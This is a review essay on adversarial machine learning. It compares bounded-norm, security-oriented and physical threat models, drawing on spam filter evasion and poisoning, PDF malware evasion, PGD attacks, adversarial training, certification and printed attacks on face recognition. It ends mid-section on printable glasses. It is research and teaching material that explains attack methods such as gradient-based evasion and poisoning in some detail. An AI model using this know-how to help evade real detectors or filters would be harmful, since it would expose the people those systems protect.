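# The gap between tractable and realistic threat models in adversarial machine learning

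## The research communities and the basic terms

Adversarial machine learning is the study of how people can deliberately make machine learning systems fail, and how to stop them. A machine learning system learns from examples. For instance, it can learn to sort new emails from enough emails that people have labelled as spam or legitimate. Anyone who profits from a wrong answer has a reason to tamper with the data the system receives. Researchers have worked on this problem since about 2004, in several communities that assume rather different attackers.

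Two attacks illustrate the distance between them. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, took photographs that a neural network recognised correctly and computed changes to the pixels too faint for a person to notice. The network then labelled the altered photographs "ostrich", whatever they showed. In 2005, filters were catching the text of spammers' advertisements, so the spammers put the text in an attached picture instead. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, a history of the field, describe how defenders then began to compare attachments with known spam pictures and to extract the words with text-recognition software. The spammers responded by adding random noise over the words, which made the pictures look like the distorted-text puzzles that websites use to keep bots out. This noise could be visible, as long as recipients could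 still read the advertisement.

### The terms, with a spammer as the example

A *model* is the learned function, which takes an input and returns a label or a score. For example, the early spam filters that Lowd and Meek (2005) attacked in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* give each word a weight, positive if it appears mostly in spam and negative if it appears mostly in legitimate mail. The filter adds up the weights of the words in a message and marks the message as spam if the total passes a threshold.

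A *deployed system* is the model together with everything around it in use: sensors, preprocessing, hand-written rules, other models, and people. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) point out in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* that an input may never reach the model. For example, a network intrusion detector may send traffic that matches a known attack down a separate path that uses no machine learning. Spammers get paid for beating the deployed system, so a message that the model would have passed earns nothing if the mail server has already refused the sender's address.

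An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has deliberately designed to make a model err. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) adopt this wording in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* and stress that the input need not be special in any way except that an adversary supplied it. Under this definition, the redrawn advertisement and the ostrich pictures are both adversarial examples. Much of the literature uses the term more narrowly, for a slightly changed version of an input that the model had got right.

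In machine learning, *evasion* means that the spammer alters a message so that a trained filter lets it through, though security people use the word for getting past a detector by any means. In *poisoning*, the spammer tampers with the data the filter learns from. Nelson and colleagues showed in 2008 how this could work against SpamBayes, a filter that learns from labelled mail. The attacker sends spam stuffed with ordinary words, the filter trains on it, and those words start to count as signs of spam, so the filter blocks legitimate mail. An attacker who controlled 1% of the training messages could make the filter unusable. A better-informed attacker could keep one particular email out of the victim's inbox 90% of the time.

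A *threat model* describes what an attacker wants, knows and can do, and how they will act. These four parts are usually called goal, knowledge, capability and strategy.

A spammer normally wants to cause what Biggio and Roli call an integrity violation, in which the spam gets through and the filter otherwise works as before. Making the filter so unreliable that users switch it off is an availability violation, and extracting private information from it is a privacy violation. Goals also differ in how specific they are. A spammer who would be happy to get any advertisement through has more options than one who must deliver a particular message.

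An attacker's knowledge can include the training data, the features the filter looks at, the learning algorithm and the learned weights. An attacker who knows all of this is "white-box" and one who cannot see inside the filter is "black-box", though papers draw these lines inconsistently. Biggio and Roli doubt that any attacker knows nothing. A spammer knows at least that the filter reads words and that it trained on email. That is enough to attempt a *transfer attack*, in which the spammer collects similar mail, trains a substitute filter, writes a message that gets past the substitute and sends it to the real one.

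An attacker's capability is what they can change and by how much. Spammers can add as many words as they like but cannot delete the product or the link. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, by Biggio, Corona and colleagues (a 2013 conference paper, posted online in 2017), describes a stricter case with malicious PDF files, where removing content is not feasible and adding content may shift several features at once. Many papers reduce capability to a maximum distance between the original and altered inputs, which makes the threat model *bounded*.

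Biggio and Roli write the attacker's strategy as an optimisation problem: among all the changes within the attacker's capability, choose the one that best serves the goal, given the attacker's knowledge. A sensible spammer therefore tries to make the filter classify a message as legitimate with high confidence, because a slight adjustment of the filter can easily block a message that only just passes.

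### Security work from 2004

Biggio and Roli date the field to Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), whose *Adversarial Classification* treats spam filtering as a game. Fawcett, in *"In vivo" spam filtering*, had already criticized data-mining researchers for treating spam as a static text classification problem, when real spam keeps changing. In Dalvi and colleagues' model, each change to a word lowers a message's spam score by a known amount and has a cost for the spammer, such as making the advertisement less effective. The spammer looks for the lowest-cost set of changes that gets the message past the filter, and makes them only if they cost less than a delivered message is worth. The filter's owner, who can do the same calculation, then builds a filter that accounts for those changes.

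To make this computable, Dalvi and colleagues assumed that each side knows all the other's costs and that the spammer knows the filter exactly, though they conceded that this was unlikely in practice. A year later, Lowd and Meek called the assumption of perfect knowledge "unrealistic" in *Adversarial Learning* and worked out how an attacker could learn enough about a filter from information available to an outsider. The disagreement over realistic attackers is therefore about as old as the field, and it began among researchers who all worked on spam.

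The good word attacks were the practical companion to that work. Lowd and Meek trained two kinds of filter on 500,000 messages labelled by Hotmail users and asked how many innocent words a spammer would have to add to get a blocked message through. Adding random dictionary words backfired because so much spam already contained them. With words common in Reuters news stories but rare in spam, about 112 were enough to get the median blocked message past one filter. The other filter, which was more accurate to begin with, took about 149 words, drawn instead from old Usenet discussions. An attacker who could send test messages and see which ones got through needed only about 30 words to get half of the blocked spam past either filter. In preliminary tests, frequent retraining made the attack less effective.

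People who ran spam filters followed this research in the trade press. *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, published in 2006 in the anti-virus and anti-spam trade publication Virus Bulletin, reviewed results including Lowd and Meek's. The same year, Barreno and colleagues published a general catalogue of attacks on learning systems, both during training and during use. Much of the vocabulary above comes from that catalogue.

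By 2013 the targets included malware detectors. Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov had built a detector for malicious PDFs and attacked it with the strongest attack they could devise, but only 0.025% of malicious files got past its nonlinear version. They suspected that the nonlinearity was protective. The two then joined Biggio, Corona and colleagues on the 2013 paper, which showed that it was not. Their earlier attack had in effect suited only linear detectors, so its failure was little evidence of how the nonlinear version would fare against a better attack. The 2013 attack starts from a malicious file and calculates the gradient, which gives the direction in which small changes lower the detector's maliciousness score fastest. It takes a step that way, pulls the file back if it has moved beyond the permitted distance, and repeats until the score stops falling. An optional term moves the file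 towards the features of known harmless files.

### Deep learning after 2013

Szegedy and colleagues arrived at a very similar calculation while studying a different problem, how neural networks represent their inputs. They tested whether a network's answer stays the same when the input changes very slightly, and found that it did not. They searched for the smallest change that would produce a chosen wrong label, and called the altered inputs "adversarial examples". The network got every one of these altered handwritten digits wrong, although it still classified about half correctly under much stronger random noise that left them hardly readable to a person. Some of the altered digits also fooled networks trained on different data.

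*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) proposed that in a model that adds up weighted inputs, tiny changes to many thousands of pixels, all in the harmful direction, add up to a large change in the total. The paper also gave a much faster way to compute these changes, and found that training on the altered images cut a network's error rate on ordinary digits from 0.94% to 0.84%. None of these contributions involves an attacker such as a spammer, but the image attack works by the same arithmetic as the good word attack. The spammer changes a few dozen features outright, while the image attack changes all of them slightly, and in both cases the weighted changes add up until the label flips.

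Biggio and Roli base their main historical claim on this resemblance. They argue that the deep learning strand developed independently and that its researchers rediscovered ideas already known in the security strand, including substitute models and repeated gradient steps. They also think the deep learning strand introduced the misconception that an adversarial example should be as small a change as possible. Measuring small changes is the right way to study how sensitive a network is, but someone testing a system's security should assume that the attacker will make changes as large as the situation allows.

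The two founding papers support the claim. Szegedy and colleagues list 13 references, none of them to work on spam, malware or the security of learning systems. Goodfellow and colleagues remark that linear classifiers have the same weakness as deep networks, but cite none of the people who had been exploiting it in spam filters for a decade. The separation was less complete by 2016, when Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio cited both Dalvi's 2004 paper and the 2013 evasion paper in the introduction to *Adversarial examples in the physical world*. But citing earlier work is a weaker connection than building on it, and Gilmer and colleagues, again including Goodfellow, still wrote in 2018 that the literature on defending against small perturbations had mostly developed "without close connections to this prior work". They relied on Biggio and Roli's review for this, so their statement is more an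 endorsement from the deep-learning side than a second piece of evidence.

Biggio and Roli also have a stake in the history they tell. In slides from 2023, PRALab, their laboratory at the University of Cagliari, presents itself as a pioneer whose gradient-based evasion attacks came "one year before adversarial examples". The evasion paper appeared at a conference in late September 2013. Szegedy and colleagues posted their paper that December and presented it at a conference the following April, so the lead was about three months, or nearly seven between conferences. This doesn't weaken the case for the older work on spam, which preceded the Szegedy paper by about nine years.

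### Physical and sensor work from 2016

Both strands had mostly assumed that the attacker gives data directly to the model. That assumption suits email but not a camera, where the attacker controls an object and the sensor turns it into the model's input. Kurakin and colleagues printed their altered images, photographed the printouts with a phone, and found that many still fooled the classifier. Around the same time, Sharif and colleagues attacked face recognition with printed spectacle frames, and Carlini and colleagues made sounds that phones, but not people, understood as commands. A later review, *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), credits the printouts and the spectacles with starting the discussion of physical adversarial examples.

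Researchers in this small field had different aims, as Kurakin and colleagues showed when they compared their work with the spectacles. They wrote that they had made no effort to help their images survive printing and were simply reporting the scientific observation that very many did, whereas Sharif and colleagues had added whatever would make a practical attack on face recognition work. Biggio and Roli mention an earlier physical deception, in which fake fingerprints made of plastic-like material fooled biometric readers before any of the spam papers appeared.

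### Where the groups publish

The research communities publish in different venues, where reviewers expect different things. The reference list of the survey *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2023) is a fair guide to the venues for the physical strand. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (Evtimov, Cui and colleagues, 2020) is an example of research on whole products, and it draws on full access to deployed systems with millions of users.

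| Strand | Typical places of publication | What counts as a contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Spam, malware and intrusion detection | KDD and ECML PKDD (data mining and machine learning), CEAS (email), the AISec workshop | An attack or defence on a task with real opponents, within the limits that task sets |
| Deep learning | ICLR, ICML, NeurIPS (machine learning) | An explanation, a cheaper or stronger attack, a better score under attack on a public dataset |
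| Physical and sensor work | CVPR, ECCV, ICPR (computer vision), the ICLR workshop track | An object or signal that still fools the model after passing through a real sensor |
| Deployed products | Trade magazines, position papers, interview studies | An account of how a working system fails, who attacks it and what defence costs |

The score in the deep learning row is usually "robust accuracy", which Evtimov and colleagues describe as the share of test inputs that a model still gets right after an attacker has altered them within a fixed distance. Researchers can use this single number to compare results across papers. The security strand has no equivalent that works across spam, PDFs and network traffic.

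These are tendencies, with many exceptions. Apruzzese and colleagues found that 63% of the 88 papers on attacking or defending machine learning at the four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021 were about computer vision. Researchers also move between the communities. Goodfellow is an author of the 2013 ostrich paper, the 2014 paper explaining adversarial examples, the 2016 paper on printed images and the 2018 critique of the perturbation literature. In July 2022 Biggio and Laskov, from the security side, ran a week-long seminar at Dagstuhl in Germany with Konrad Rieck and Google's Nicholas Carlini, who was known for breaking neural network defences. According to the seminar's report, *Security of Machine Learning*, one question for the participants was which attacks are most likely to occur in practice. A working group titled "Letting attackers pay for the beer" included Carlini,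 Laskov, David Freeman of Meta and Kevin Roundy of Norton.

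## The case for bounded threat models

Much of the deep learning research on adversarial examples studies a single game. The attacker receives a picture x with the correct label y and adds a change δ whose size, ‖δ‖ₚ, must stay within a fixed budget ε. The attacker tries to make the model's *loss* as large as possible. The loss is a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse, and training adjusts the model's weights to make it small.

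Researchers who defend bounded threat models argue that fixed limits on the attacker make exact claims and proofs possible, and that a model that fails even against this limited attacker is unlikely to be secure against a stronger one. They don't claim that real attackers keep to these limits.

### Measuring a change

A *norm* is a rule for measuring the size of a change, and the p in ‖δ‖ₚ indicates which norm is used. Under the ℓ∞ norm, the size is the largest change to any single value in the picture. The ℓ₂ norm is straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The ℓ₁ norm adds up the changes, ignoring their signs, and the ℓ₀ norm counts how many values changed.

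CIFAR-10, the dataset in many of these experiments, contains photographs in ten classes, such as frogs and ships. Each photograph is 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so the model receives 3,072 numbers. Researchers divide the raw values, which run from 0 to 255, by 255 to put them between 0 and 1. The usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 therefore lets the attacker change every value by up to eight steps on the original scale. The usual budgets for ℓ₂ and ℓ₁ are 0.5 and 12.

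These budgets allow quite different changes. Moving all 3,072 values by 8/255 gives a change with an ℓ₂ size of about 1.74, more than three times the ℓ₂ budget. An ℓ₁ budget of 12 allows a dozen values to move from 0 to 1, which exceeds the ℓ∞ budget.

A model's *robust error* is the share of inputs on which the attacker can win:

robust error(f, ε) = Pr[ there is a δ with ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε such that f(x + δ) ≠ y ]

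Here f is the model, and the probability is over pictures and labels drawn at random from the data. With ε = 0 this is the ordinary error rate. Subtracting it from 1 gives the robust accuracy. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, use a more general version that averages the worst loss the attacker can cause:

E[ max L(f(x + δ), y) ], where the maximum is over all δ within the budget

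If the loss L is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the two formulas give the same number.

### Why tiny changes add up

A linear classifier gives a numerical example of the effect that Goodfellow and colleagues described in 2014. Suppose it multiplies each of a picture's 3,072 values by a weight of either +0.01 or −0.01, adds up the results, and labels the picture "ship" if the total is positive and "frog" if it is negative. One picture scores +0.5, so the classifier labels it "ship".

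The attacker lowers each value that has a positive weight by 8/255 and raises each value that has a negative weight by 8/255. One such change moves the score by only 0.01 × 8/255, or about 0.0003. But all of them push the score the same way, so together they lower it by

3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 0.96

and the score falls to about −0.46, which is a "frog". (This assumes that no value was already too close to 0 or 1 to move.) If the attacker had chosen the direction of each change by coin toss, most of them would have cancelled out and the score would typically have moved by about 0.017, some 55 times less. Random noise is therefore a poor test for this weakness.

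For a linear classifier, the same sum also proves that no change within the budget can move the score by more than 0.96, so a picture that scores +2 is safe. A deep network has no such simple formula, so researchers have to search for the worst change or bound its effect.

### Searching for the worst change

The standard search is *projected gradient descent*. It follows the same pattern as the 2013 attack on PDF detectors by Biggio, Corona and colleagues. For the ℓ∞ game it works like this:

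1. Start from the picture plus a random change within the budget.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the 3,072 values.
3. Move every value a small step, such as 2/255, in the direction that makes the loss grow.
4. Cut back any value that is now more than 8/255 from the original, or outside the range from 0 to 1. This is the "projection".
5. Return to step 2, and stop after a fixed number of rounds.

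One round replaces δ with clip(δ + α · sign(∇L), −ε, ε), where α is the step size. One large step would be enough for a linear classifier, where the best direction is the same everywhere, but in a deep network the direction changes along the way, so the attack repeats the step. The attack can also get stuck and miss an adversarial example that exists.

*Adversarial training* puts this search inside the training of the network. For each batch of training pictures, the computer first attacks the current network and then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the attacked pictures, with their original labels. The goal is to choose the weights θ that solve

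min over θ of E[ max L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

so the defender minimises what the attacker maximises. Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, use ten attack steps per picture, which means about eleven passes through the network where ordinary training needs one.

The search only approximates the maximum loss, so the defender is minimising a lower bound on it, as the tutorial *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras et al., 2026) explains. The network may have learned to resist this search while remaining vulnerable to a better one, and the only way to check is to try every known attack.

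### Proving that no change works

*Certification* is the attempt to prove robustness rather than test it with attacks. A certificate is a distance from a particular input within which the model's answer cannot change. The true robust accuracy lies between the lower bound given by certificates and the upper bound given by attacks.

Computing the exact safe distance is infeasible for large networks. Brau and colleagues note that complete verification of a common type of network is NP-complete, so no known method can handle every case in reasonable time. Practical methods instead compute a distance that is safe but may be much smaller than the exact one.

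Interval bound propagation starts with a range for each pixel value, for instance 0.50 ± 8/255, and calculates how far each later number in the network could vary. If the lowest possible score for "ship" is still above the highest possible score for every other label, no pixel change within those ranges can alter the answer. The ranges tend to widen at every layer, so the network needs special training to keep them narrow. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) add in *Position*, a critique of certification, that the time and memory this takes grow with the size of the model.

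Randomised smoothing works with almost any network. The defender adds random noise to the picture many times, runs the network on every noisy copy, and answers with the majority vote. A small change by the attacker can shift the votes only so much, which gives a certified ℓ₂ distance of

r = (σ/2) × [Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)]

where σ is the amount of noise, p₁ is a cautious low estimate of the winner's share of the vote, p₂ is a cautious high estimate of the runner-up's, and Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 0.5 and shares of 90% and 10%, r is about 0.64. The guarantee is statistical, and a more confident one needs more votes.

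The approach that Brau and colleagues favour limits how fast the network's scores can change. A network has *Lipschitz constant* L if moving the input by some distance moves the output by at most L times that distance. Chaining layers multiplies their constants, so designers build every layer with a constant of at most 1, and the whole network then has one too. The certified ℓ₂ distance is

r = (top score − second score) / (L × √2)

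If a network has Lipschitz constant L = 1 and its top score leads by 0.4, no change to the input with an ℓ₂ norm below about 0.28 can alter the predicted class. Computing this certificate takes a single run of the network. However, a network not trained to produce large leads will have certificates that are correct but close to zero.

### Three reasons to study robustness

Whether bounded threat models are worth having depends on what they are for. Carlini, Goodfellow and colleagues list three reasons to evaluate a model's robustness.

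*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* gives several reasons to study defenses against adversarial examples, one of which is to protect a system from someone who will attack it. Its examples include getting malware past a detector and an advertisement past an ad-blocker. It also mentions making a self-driving car misread a road sign, but concedes in a footnote that real attackers may have little financial motive to harm such cars.

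Another reason to use bounded threat models is to learn how a model behaves in the worst case, whether or not anyone is attacking. If a system fails once in a billion random situations, a million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure. A deliberate search might find it quickly, and if a strong search finds no failures, that is evidence that they won't occur by chance either. Brau and colleagues make the same point about noise in sensors and signals. They use the word "attack" for convenience and note that their mathematics doesn't require intent.

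Finally, robustness measures how far machine learning is from human abilities. In 2019, image classifiers were close to human accuracy on ordinary pictures, yet small perturbations could reduce them to guessing. Carlini and colleagues took this to suggest that machines and people make decisions in fundamentally different ways, though they noted that some adversarial examples also appear to fool people who see a picture only briefly.

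Real attackers would not keep to an ℓ∞ budget. This matters little when the aim is to test worst-case behavior or to compare models with people, but it matters a lot when the aim is security. Carlini and colleagues say that the motivation should shape the evaluation, so a paper about stopping a particular spammer needs different tests from one about the worst case of a car's vision system.

### Claims that an experiment can refute

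"On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness" says that every defence should come with a precise threat model, whatever its purpose. Without one, the paper argues, claims about a defence are often "either not falsifiable or trivially falsifiable". An attacker with no limits can replace a picture of a ship with a picture of a frog, or flip bits in the network's memory, and no defence can prevent that. If the limits are vague, the defender can dismiss any successful attack as out of bounds.

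A numerical budget settles disputes over whether an attack breaks a defence. If a defence is said to resist ℓ₂ changes of up to 1.5, then a change of 1.4 that fools it refutes the claim. An attack that uses a different norm may be useful research, but Carlini and colleagues would not count it as a break, because it falls outside the claim. Some researchers who study attacks on language models now call for similar formal sub-problems.

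Carlini and colleagues also tell defenders to assume that the attacker understands the defence completely, which is a long-standing principle in cryptography. A defender may keep a small secret, like an encryption key, if it is easy to replace and impossible to extract by querying the system. A defence that withstands a fully informed attacker also withstands a less informed one, but the reverse does not follow.

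Fixed budgets also make results comparable. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests every model with the same attacks at the same budgets. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) counted 186 adversarially trained models on the leaderboard across three image datasets. Certification also requires a bound of some kind, because a proof has to cover a definite set of changes.

### Necessary but not sufficient

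For security, the most important argument is that a model which fails under norm-bounded changes will also fail under realistic ones. Carlini and colleagues think this is "almost certainly the case", though they call the norm-bounded threat model "highly limited" and say that robustness to it does not imply robustness to more realistic attacks. On this view, robustness to bounded changes is necessary for security but not sufficient, and researchers may as well start with the threat model they can define.

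A model that fails against a bounded attacker will also fail against a real attacker who can do everything the bounded one can. For example, someone who uploads an image file to a website with an automatic filter can set every pixel to any value. If the filter's model fails when pixel values change by 8/255, it fails against that person. Gilmer and colleagues looked for realistic attackers who can make only small changes, but this argument also applies to attackers who can make larger ones.

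The argument does not hold where a real attacker lacks some of the bounded attacker's powers. Someone writing a malicious PDF, for example, cannot set a detector's features one by one. The detector could fail under a small change in its features that no working file can produce, and that failure would not matter. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that most research silently assumes direct access to the input features, which can be hard to get in malware detection and language. So "almost certainly" is about right for uploaded images but too strong as a general rule.

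### Defences that broke

Most published defences failed even under bounded threat models. Carlini and colleagues cite 17 papers from 2016 to early 2019 that showed earlier evaluations to be wrong or incomplete. Typically, a team tested its new defence against existing attacks, which failed, and another team then broke it with an attack designed for that defence.

Defences have often appeared robust because of *gradient masking*. Some make the loss flat or jagged near the input, for instance by rounding the pixel values. The gradient then gives no useful direction and projected gradient descent stalls, although the adversarial examples still exist. An attacker who knows about the defence can get round this by estimating a useful direction from the model's outputs on many queries, or by choosing a different loss function. Carlini and colleagues therefore consider tests with off-the-shelf attacks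 of very limited use and insist on *adaptive* attacks, which are designed to defeat the particular defence.

One can read this history as a failure of the programme or as a success of its rules, since exact claims allowed other teams to refute the defences so quickly. Evaluations have improved since. In 2020 Croce and Hein released AutoAttack, which runs four attacks in sequence with no settings to adjust, and it became the standard test on RobustBench.

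Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, checked how close AutoAttack comes to the worst case. They assembled a large pool of attacks, chose the best combinations using 17 defended models, and tested them on 13 others. At the usual ℓ∞ budgets, AutoAttack was stronger by 0.2 percentage points on average. Under ℓ₂, the new combinations lowered robust accuracy by 1.5 points more than AutoAttack on average, and one ImageNet model's robust accuracy fell from 20.3% to 15.5%. The ℓ∞ scores that researchers quote most often therefore look fairly reliable. However, the pool contained only gradient-based attacks, so it could not fairly test a defence that hides its gradients.

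Those scores are still some way from a solution. According to Bunzel, the most robust CIFAR-10 model on the leaderboard classifies 75.28% of pictures correctly under attack at 8/255. More than a decade after the ostrich pictures, it still gets about a quarter wrong, even though there are only ten classes and people barely notice the changes. None of the 98 models in that category is newer than 2024.

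Robust models are also less accurate on pictures that nobody has attacked. The top one gets 93.6% of those right, against 99.5% for the best ordinary classifier. Part of the difference comes from the design of the networks, so Bunzel also compared robust models with ordinary ones of the same architecture. The average gap ranged from 4.0 percentage points on CIFAR-10 under ℓ₂ to 14.0 on the similar but harder CIFAR-100 under ℓ∞. A company that adopts a robust model accepts this lower accuracy even if the model is rarely attacked.

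### When the attacker makes a different kind of change

High accuracy under one bounded threat model is often a poor guide to accuracy under another. Scionis and colleagues tested a CIFAR-10 model trained against ℓ∞ changes. It kept 67.9% accuracy under ℓ∞ at 8/255 and 70.1% under ℓ₂ at 0.5, but only 9.5% under ℓ₁ at 12. Its training had never included attacks that make large changes to a few values. A model trained against ℓ₁ changes kept 51.7% under ℓ₁, but it did worse than the first model under ℓ₂ (62.2%) and much worse under ℓ∞ (35.7%).

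Even within one norm, the choice of ε affects which defence looks best. When Scionis and colleagues varied the ℓ₂ budget on CIFAR-10, 17 of the 20 models moved by at least five places in the ranking. A leaderboard's single score makes results easy to compare, but it depends partly on the ε chosen. Scionis and colleagues recommend reporting the whole curve of robust accuracy against ε.

Changes that no norm describes well can be worse. Dai and colleagues took a network that had trained against ℓ∞ changes and tried 12 kinds of attack on it:

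| Change to the picture | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 85.53% |
| ℓ∞ at 8/255, as in training | 50.98% |
| ℓ₂ at 0.5 | 59.36% |
| Shift in colours | 56.27% |
| Artificial snow | 36.79% |
| Slight spatial distortion | 6.34% |
| Whichever of the 12 attacks works best on each picture | 1.31% |

The spatial distortion moves parts of the picture slightly. This hardly matters to a person, but moving an edge by one pixel can change the values along it by far more than 8/255.

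Defenders can respond to a new attack by adding it to the training, and this works up to a point. Dai and colleagues trained a network on four kinds of change at once, always using the most damaging one, and it classified 37.44% of pictures correctly when the attacker could pick any of the four. Training took 61 hours. Adding the attacks one after another, as a defender would have to if they appeared over the years, took under 27 hours and reached 34.92%. A network that was simply trained on each new attack tended to lose its resistance to earlier ones. In one case, training against spatial distortion cut accuracy under ℓ₂ changes from 69.7% to 45.45%.

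Training a network to resist one kind of change can also make it more robust to others, if the training encourages this. Dai and colleagues proved that the gap between a network's losses under two attacks is limited by how far each attack can move the network's scores, up to a small sampling term. They then added a training penalty for large movements in the scores. In a network trained only on ℓ₂ changes, the penalty raised accuracy under spatial distortion from 2.08% to 48.23%. But in the 12-attack test, no form of the penalty that they tried achieved more than 8.36% accuracy when the attacker could choose freely among all 12 attacks.

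*Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a workshop funded by the US National Science Foundation, criticises many robustness methods for their "narrow and artificial threat models". It points out that real disturbances to a vision system come from rain, fog, or objects that people have altered. This is a fair objection to anyone who presents an ℓ∞ score as a measure of safety on the road. Defenders of bounded threat models can answer that their definitions allow any measure of similarity and that norms are only the most convenient, but most work so far has used norms.

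### What a certificate guarantees

Certification avoids the problem of broken defences, because a correct proof holds against attacks that nobody has invented yet. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) reports the best recent results with Lipschitz methods, using networks of up to two billion parameters. Certified accuracy in this work is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and whose classification provably stays the same under any change within the ℓ₂ budget.

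| Dataset | ℓ₂ budget | Accuracy on unaltered pictures | Certified accuracy | Brightness steps if every value moves equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 36/255 | 92.7% | 81.7% | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10 | 72/255 | 92.7% | 68.6% | 1.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 108/255 | 92.7% | 55.8% | 1.9 |
| ImageNet | 36/255 | 57.0% | 41.2% | 0.09 |
| ImageNet | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% | 0.66 |

Progress is quick: on ImageNet at a budget of 1, the best earlier Lipschitz model in the paper's comparison reached 14.2%. But the guarantees are still small, as the last column shows. It gives the largest ℓ∞ change that the certificate fully covers, which is the ℓ₂ budget divided by the square root of the number of values in the picture (assuming ImageNet pictures of 224 by 224 pixels). The 81.7% and the leaderboard's 75.28% measure robustness to different changes. The leaderboard's attacker can change every value by eight steps,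 whereas this certificate covers changing a single value by 36 steps but not changing every value by one.

Cullen and colleagues include this mismatch between norms in a wider argument that certified robustness does not yet imply security. The attacker needs only one change that works and can choose the norm, so a certificate in the wrong norm may give the defender unfounded confidence. The guarantee usually doesn't cover rotations and shifts of the image, or attacks on the training data.

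Cullen and colleagues object mainly to how certificates are interpreted. A certificate guarantees that the classifier's answer will stay the same within a certain distance of the input, but that answer may already be wrong. Papers often describe this distance as the distance to the nearest adversarial example. If an attacker alters a picture of a ship so that the classifier labels it "frog" with enough confidence, the altered picture gets a certificate too, which guarantees that small changes will not restore the correct label. Cullen and colleagues add that a classifier that gave every input the same answer with the same confidence would certify every input and be useless. Worse, an attacker who can see the certificates learns where not to look for adversarial examples and can search more efficiently, so they recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model.

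Brau and colleagues, who want more certification, agree that a certificate establishes that an answer is "*stable*, not that it is *correct*". The benchmarks already allow for this, because certified accuracy counts only the pictures that the model gets right, so a classifier that always gives the same answer would score about 10% on CIFAR-10. If an attacker starts from pictures like those in the test set and stays within the budget, the model will be right at least as often as its certified accuracy indicates. The objection matters more for someone who runs the model and reads the certificate of a single incoming picture, because they can't tell whether an attacker has already altered it.

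Cullen and colleagues consider the argument that a partial guarantee is better than none. They answer that the word "guaranteed" may lead organisations to neglect other protections, and they warn of "security theater". They support this by analogy with privacy technology but give no example of a company that relaxed its security because of a certificate. Such examples would be hard to find because, by their account, certification research has remained far from deployment. They want the research to continue, with certificates that match plausible attackers (such as ones that limit the number of edits to a sequence), fair comparisons of computing requirements, and tests on data that resembles real use.

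## The case for studying physical attacks

A *physical attack* works through objects, light, sound or signals that reach a system's sensors. An attacker who wants a car to misread a road sign can put something on the sign or shine a light at the camera, but doesn't control how the lens, the sensor and the car's software then turn the scene into numbers.

Researchers who study physical attacks argue that these constraints change which attacks exist. A camera fails to capture many tiny changes to pixel values, so the physical attacker can't use much of what works for the bounded attacker. But a sticker can turn part of a sign from red to black, a change far larger than any usual ℓ∞ budget allows, and still pass for graffiti. Testing a model against the bounded attacker is therefore a poor substitute for testing it against the physical one.

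### What a camera does to a small change

In a physical attack, an altered picture is printed and photographed before it reaches the model, and each step changes it. The printer can't produce some colours and gets others slightly wrong. The colours the camera records also depend on the light falling on the paper. From further away or at an angle, the pattern covers fewer of the camera's pixels, so each pixel blends neighbouring parts of it. The sensor adds noise, the camera compresses the file, and software crops and resizes the picture to fit the model.

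Blending does the most harm to fine patterns. Suppose an attack raises one pixel value by 8/255 and lowers the value beside it by 8/255, because the model gives them weights of opposite sign. If the camera averages the two, the changes cancel. A brighter room, by contrast, raises both values and leaves the difference intact.

Kurakin and colleagues measured these losses in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2016) by printing and photographing adversarial images. They knew the classifier's weights and photographed the prints indoors, from roughly straight in front. Each test used 102 images, and all three attacks below had an ℓ∞ budget of 16/255. The *destruction rate* is the share of successful digital attacks that stopped working after printing and photographing.

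| Attack | Accuracy on the altered files | Accuracy on photos of the printouts | Destruction rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One large step | 36.3% | 36.4% | 12.5% |
| Many small steps away from the correct label | 28.4% | 49.0% | 40.4% |
| Many small steps towards the least likely label | 1.0% | 60.0% | 72.2% |

For comparison, the classifier got between 71% and 80% of the unaltered printouts right. The attack that worked best on image files was the least effective on printouts. Kurakin and colleagues suggested that repeated small steps produce subtler patterns, which are easier to destroy. Their tests with simulated distortions fit this explanation. Changing the brightness or contrast undid fewer than 5% of the first two kinds of attack. Blur, noise and JPEG compression could undo 80% to 90% of the attacks that used many small steps.

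Subtle changes can survive printing if the attacker plans for it. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) repeated the experiment with six images and perturbation budgets from 2/255 to 16/255. Ordinary attacks failed once printed. Attacks that accounted for printing distortion cut accuracy to zero in many cases, but did poorly on the original files. The sample is small, but together with the 2016 reversal, the result supports the claim that testing attacks on files doesn't show which ones will work on objects.

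### Glasses in printable colours

Kurakin and colleagues could change every pixel slightly. In 2016, Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues, in *Accessorize to a Crime*, studied an attacker who could change only the frames of a pair of glasses, but could change them completely. They wanted an attack that bystanders would not notice. Heavy make-up can also defeat face recognition, but it may draw a guard's attention. Someone in odd glasses can also plausibly blame the machine for any mistake.

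The pattern had to use colours that a printer can produce, so the researchers added a penalty to the attack's objective, the non-printability score:

NPS = Σ over colours c in the pattern of [ Π over printable colours p of |c − p| ]

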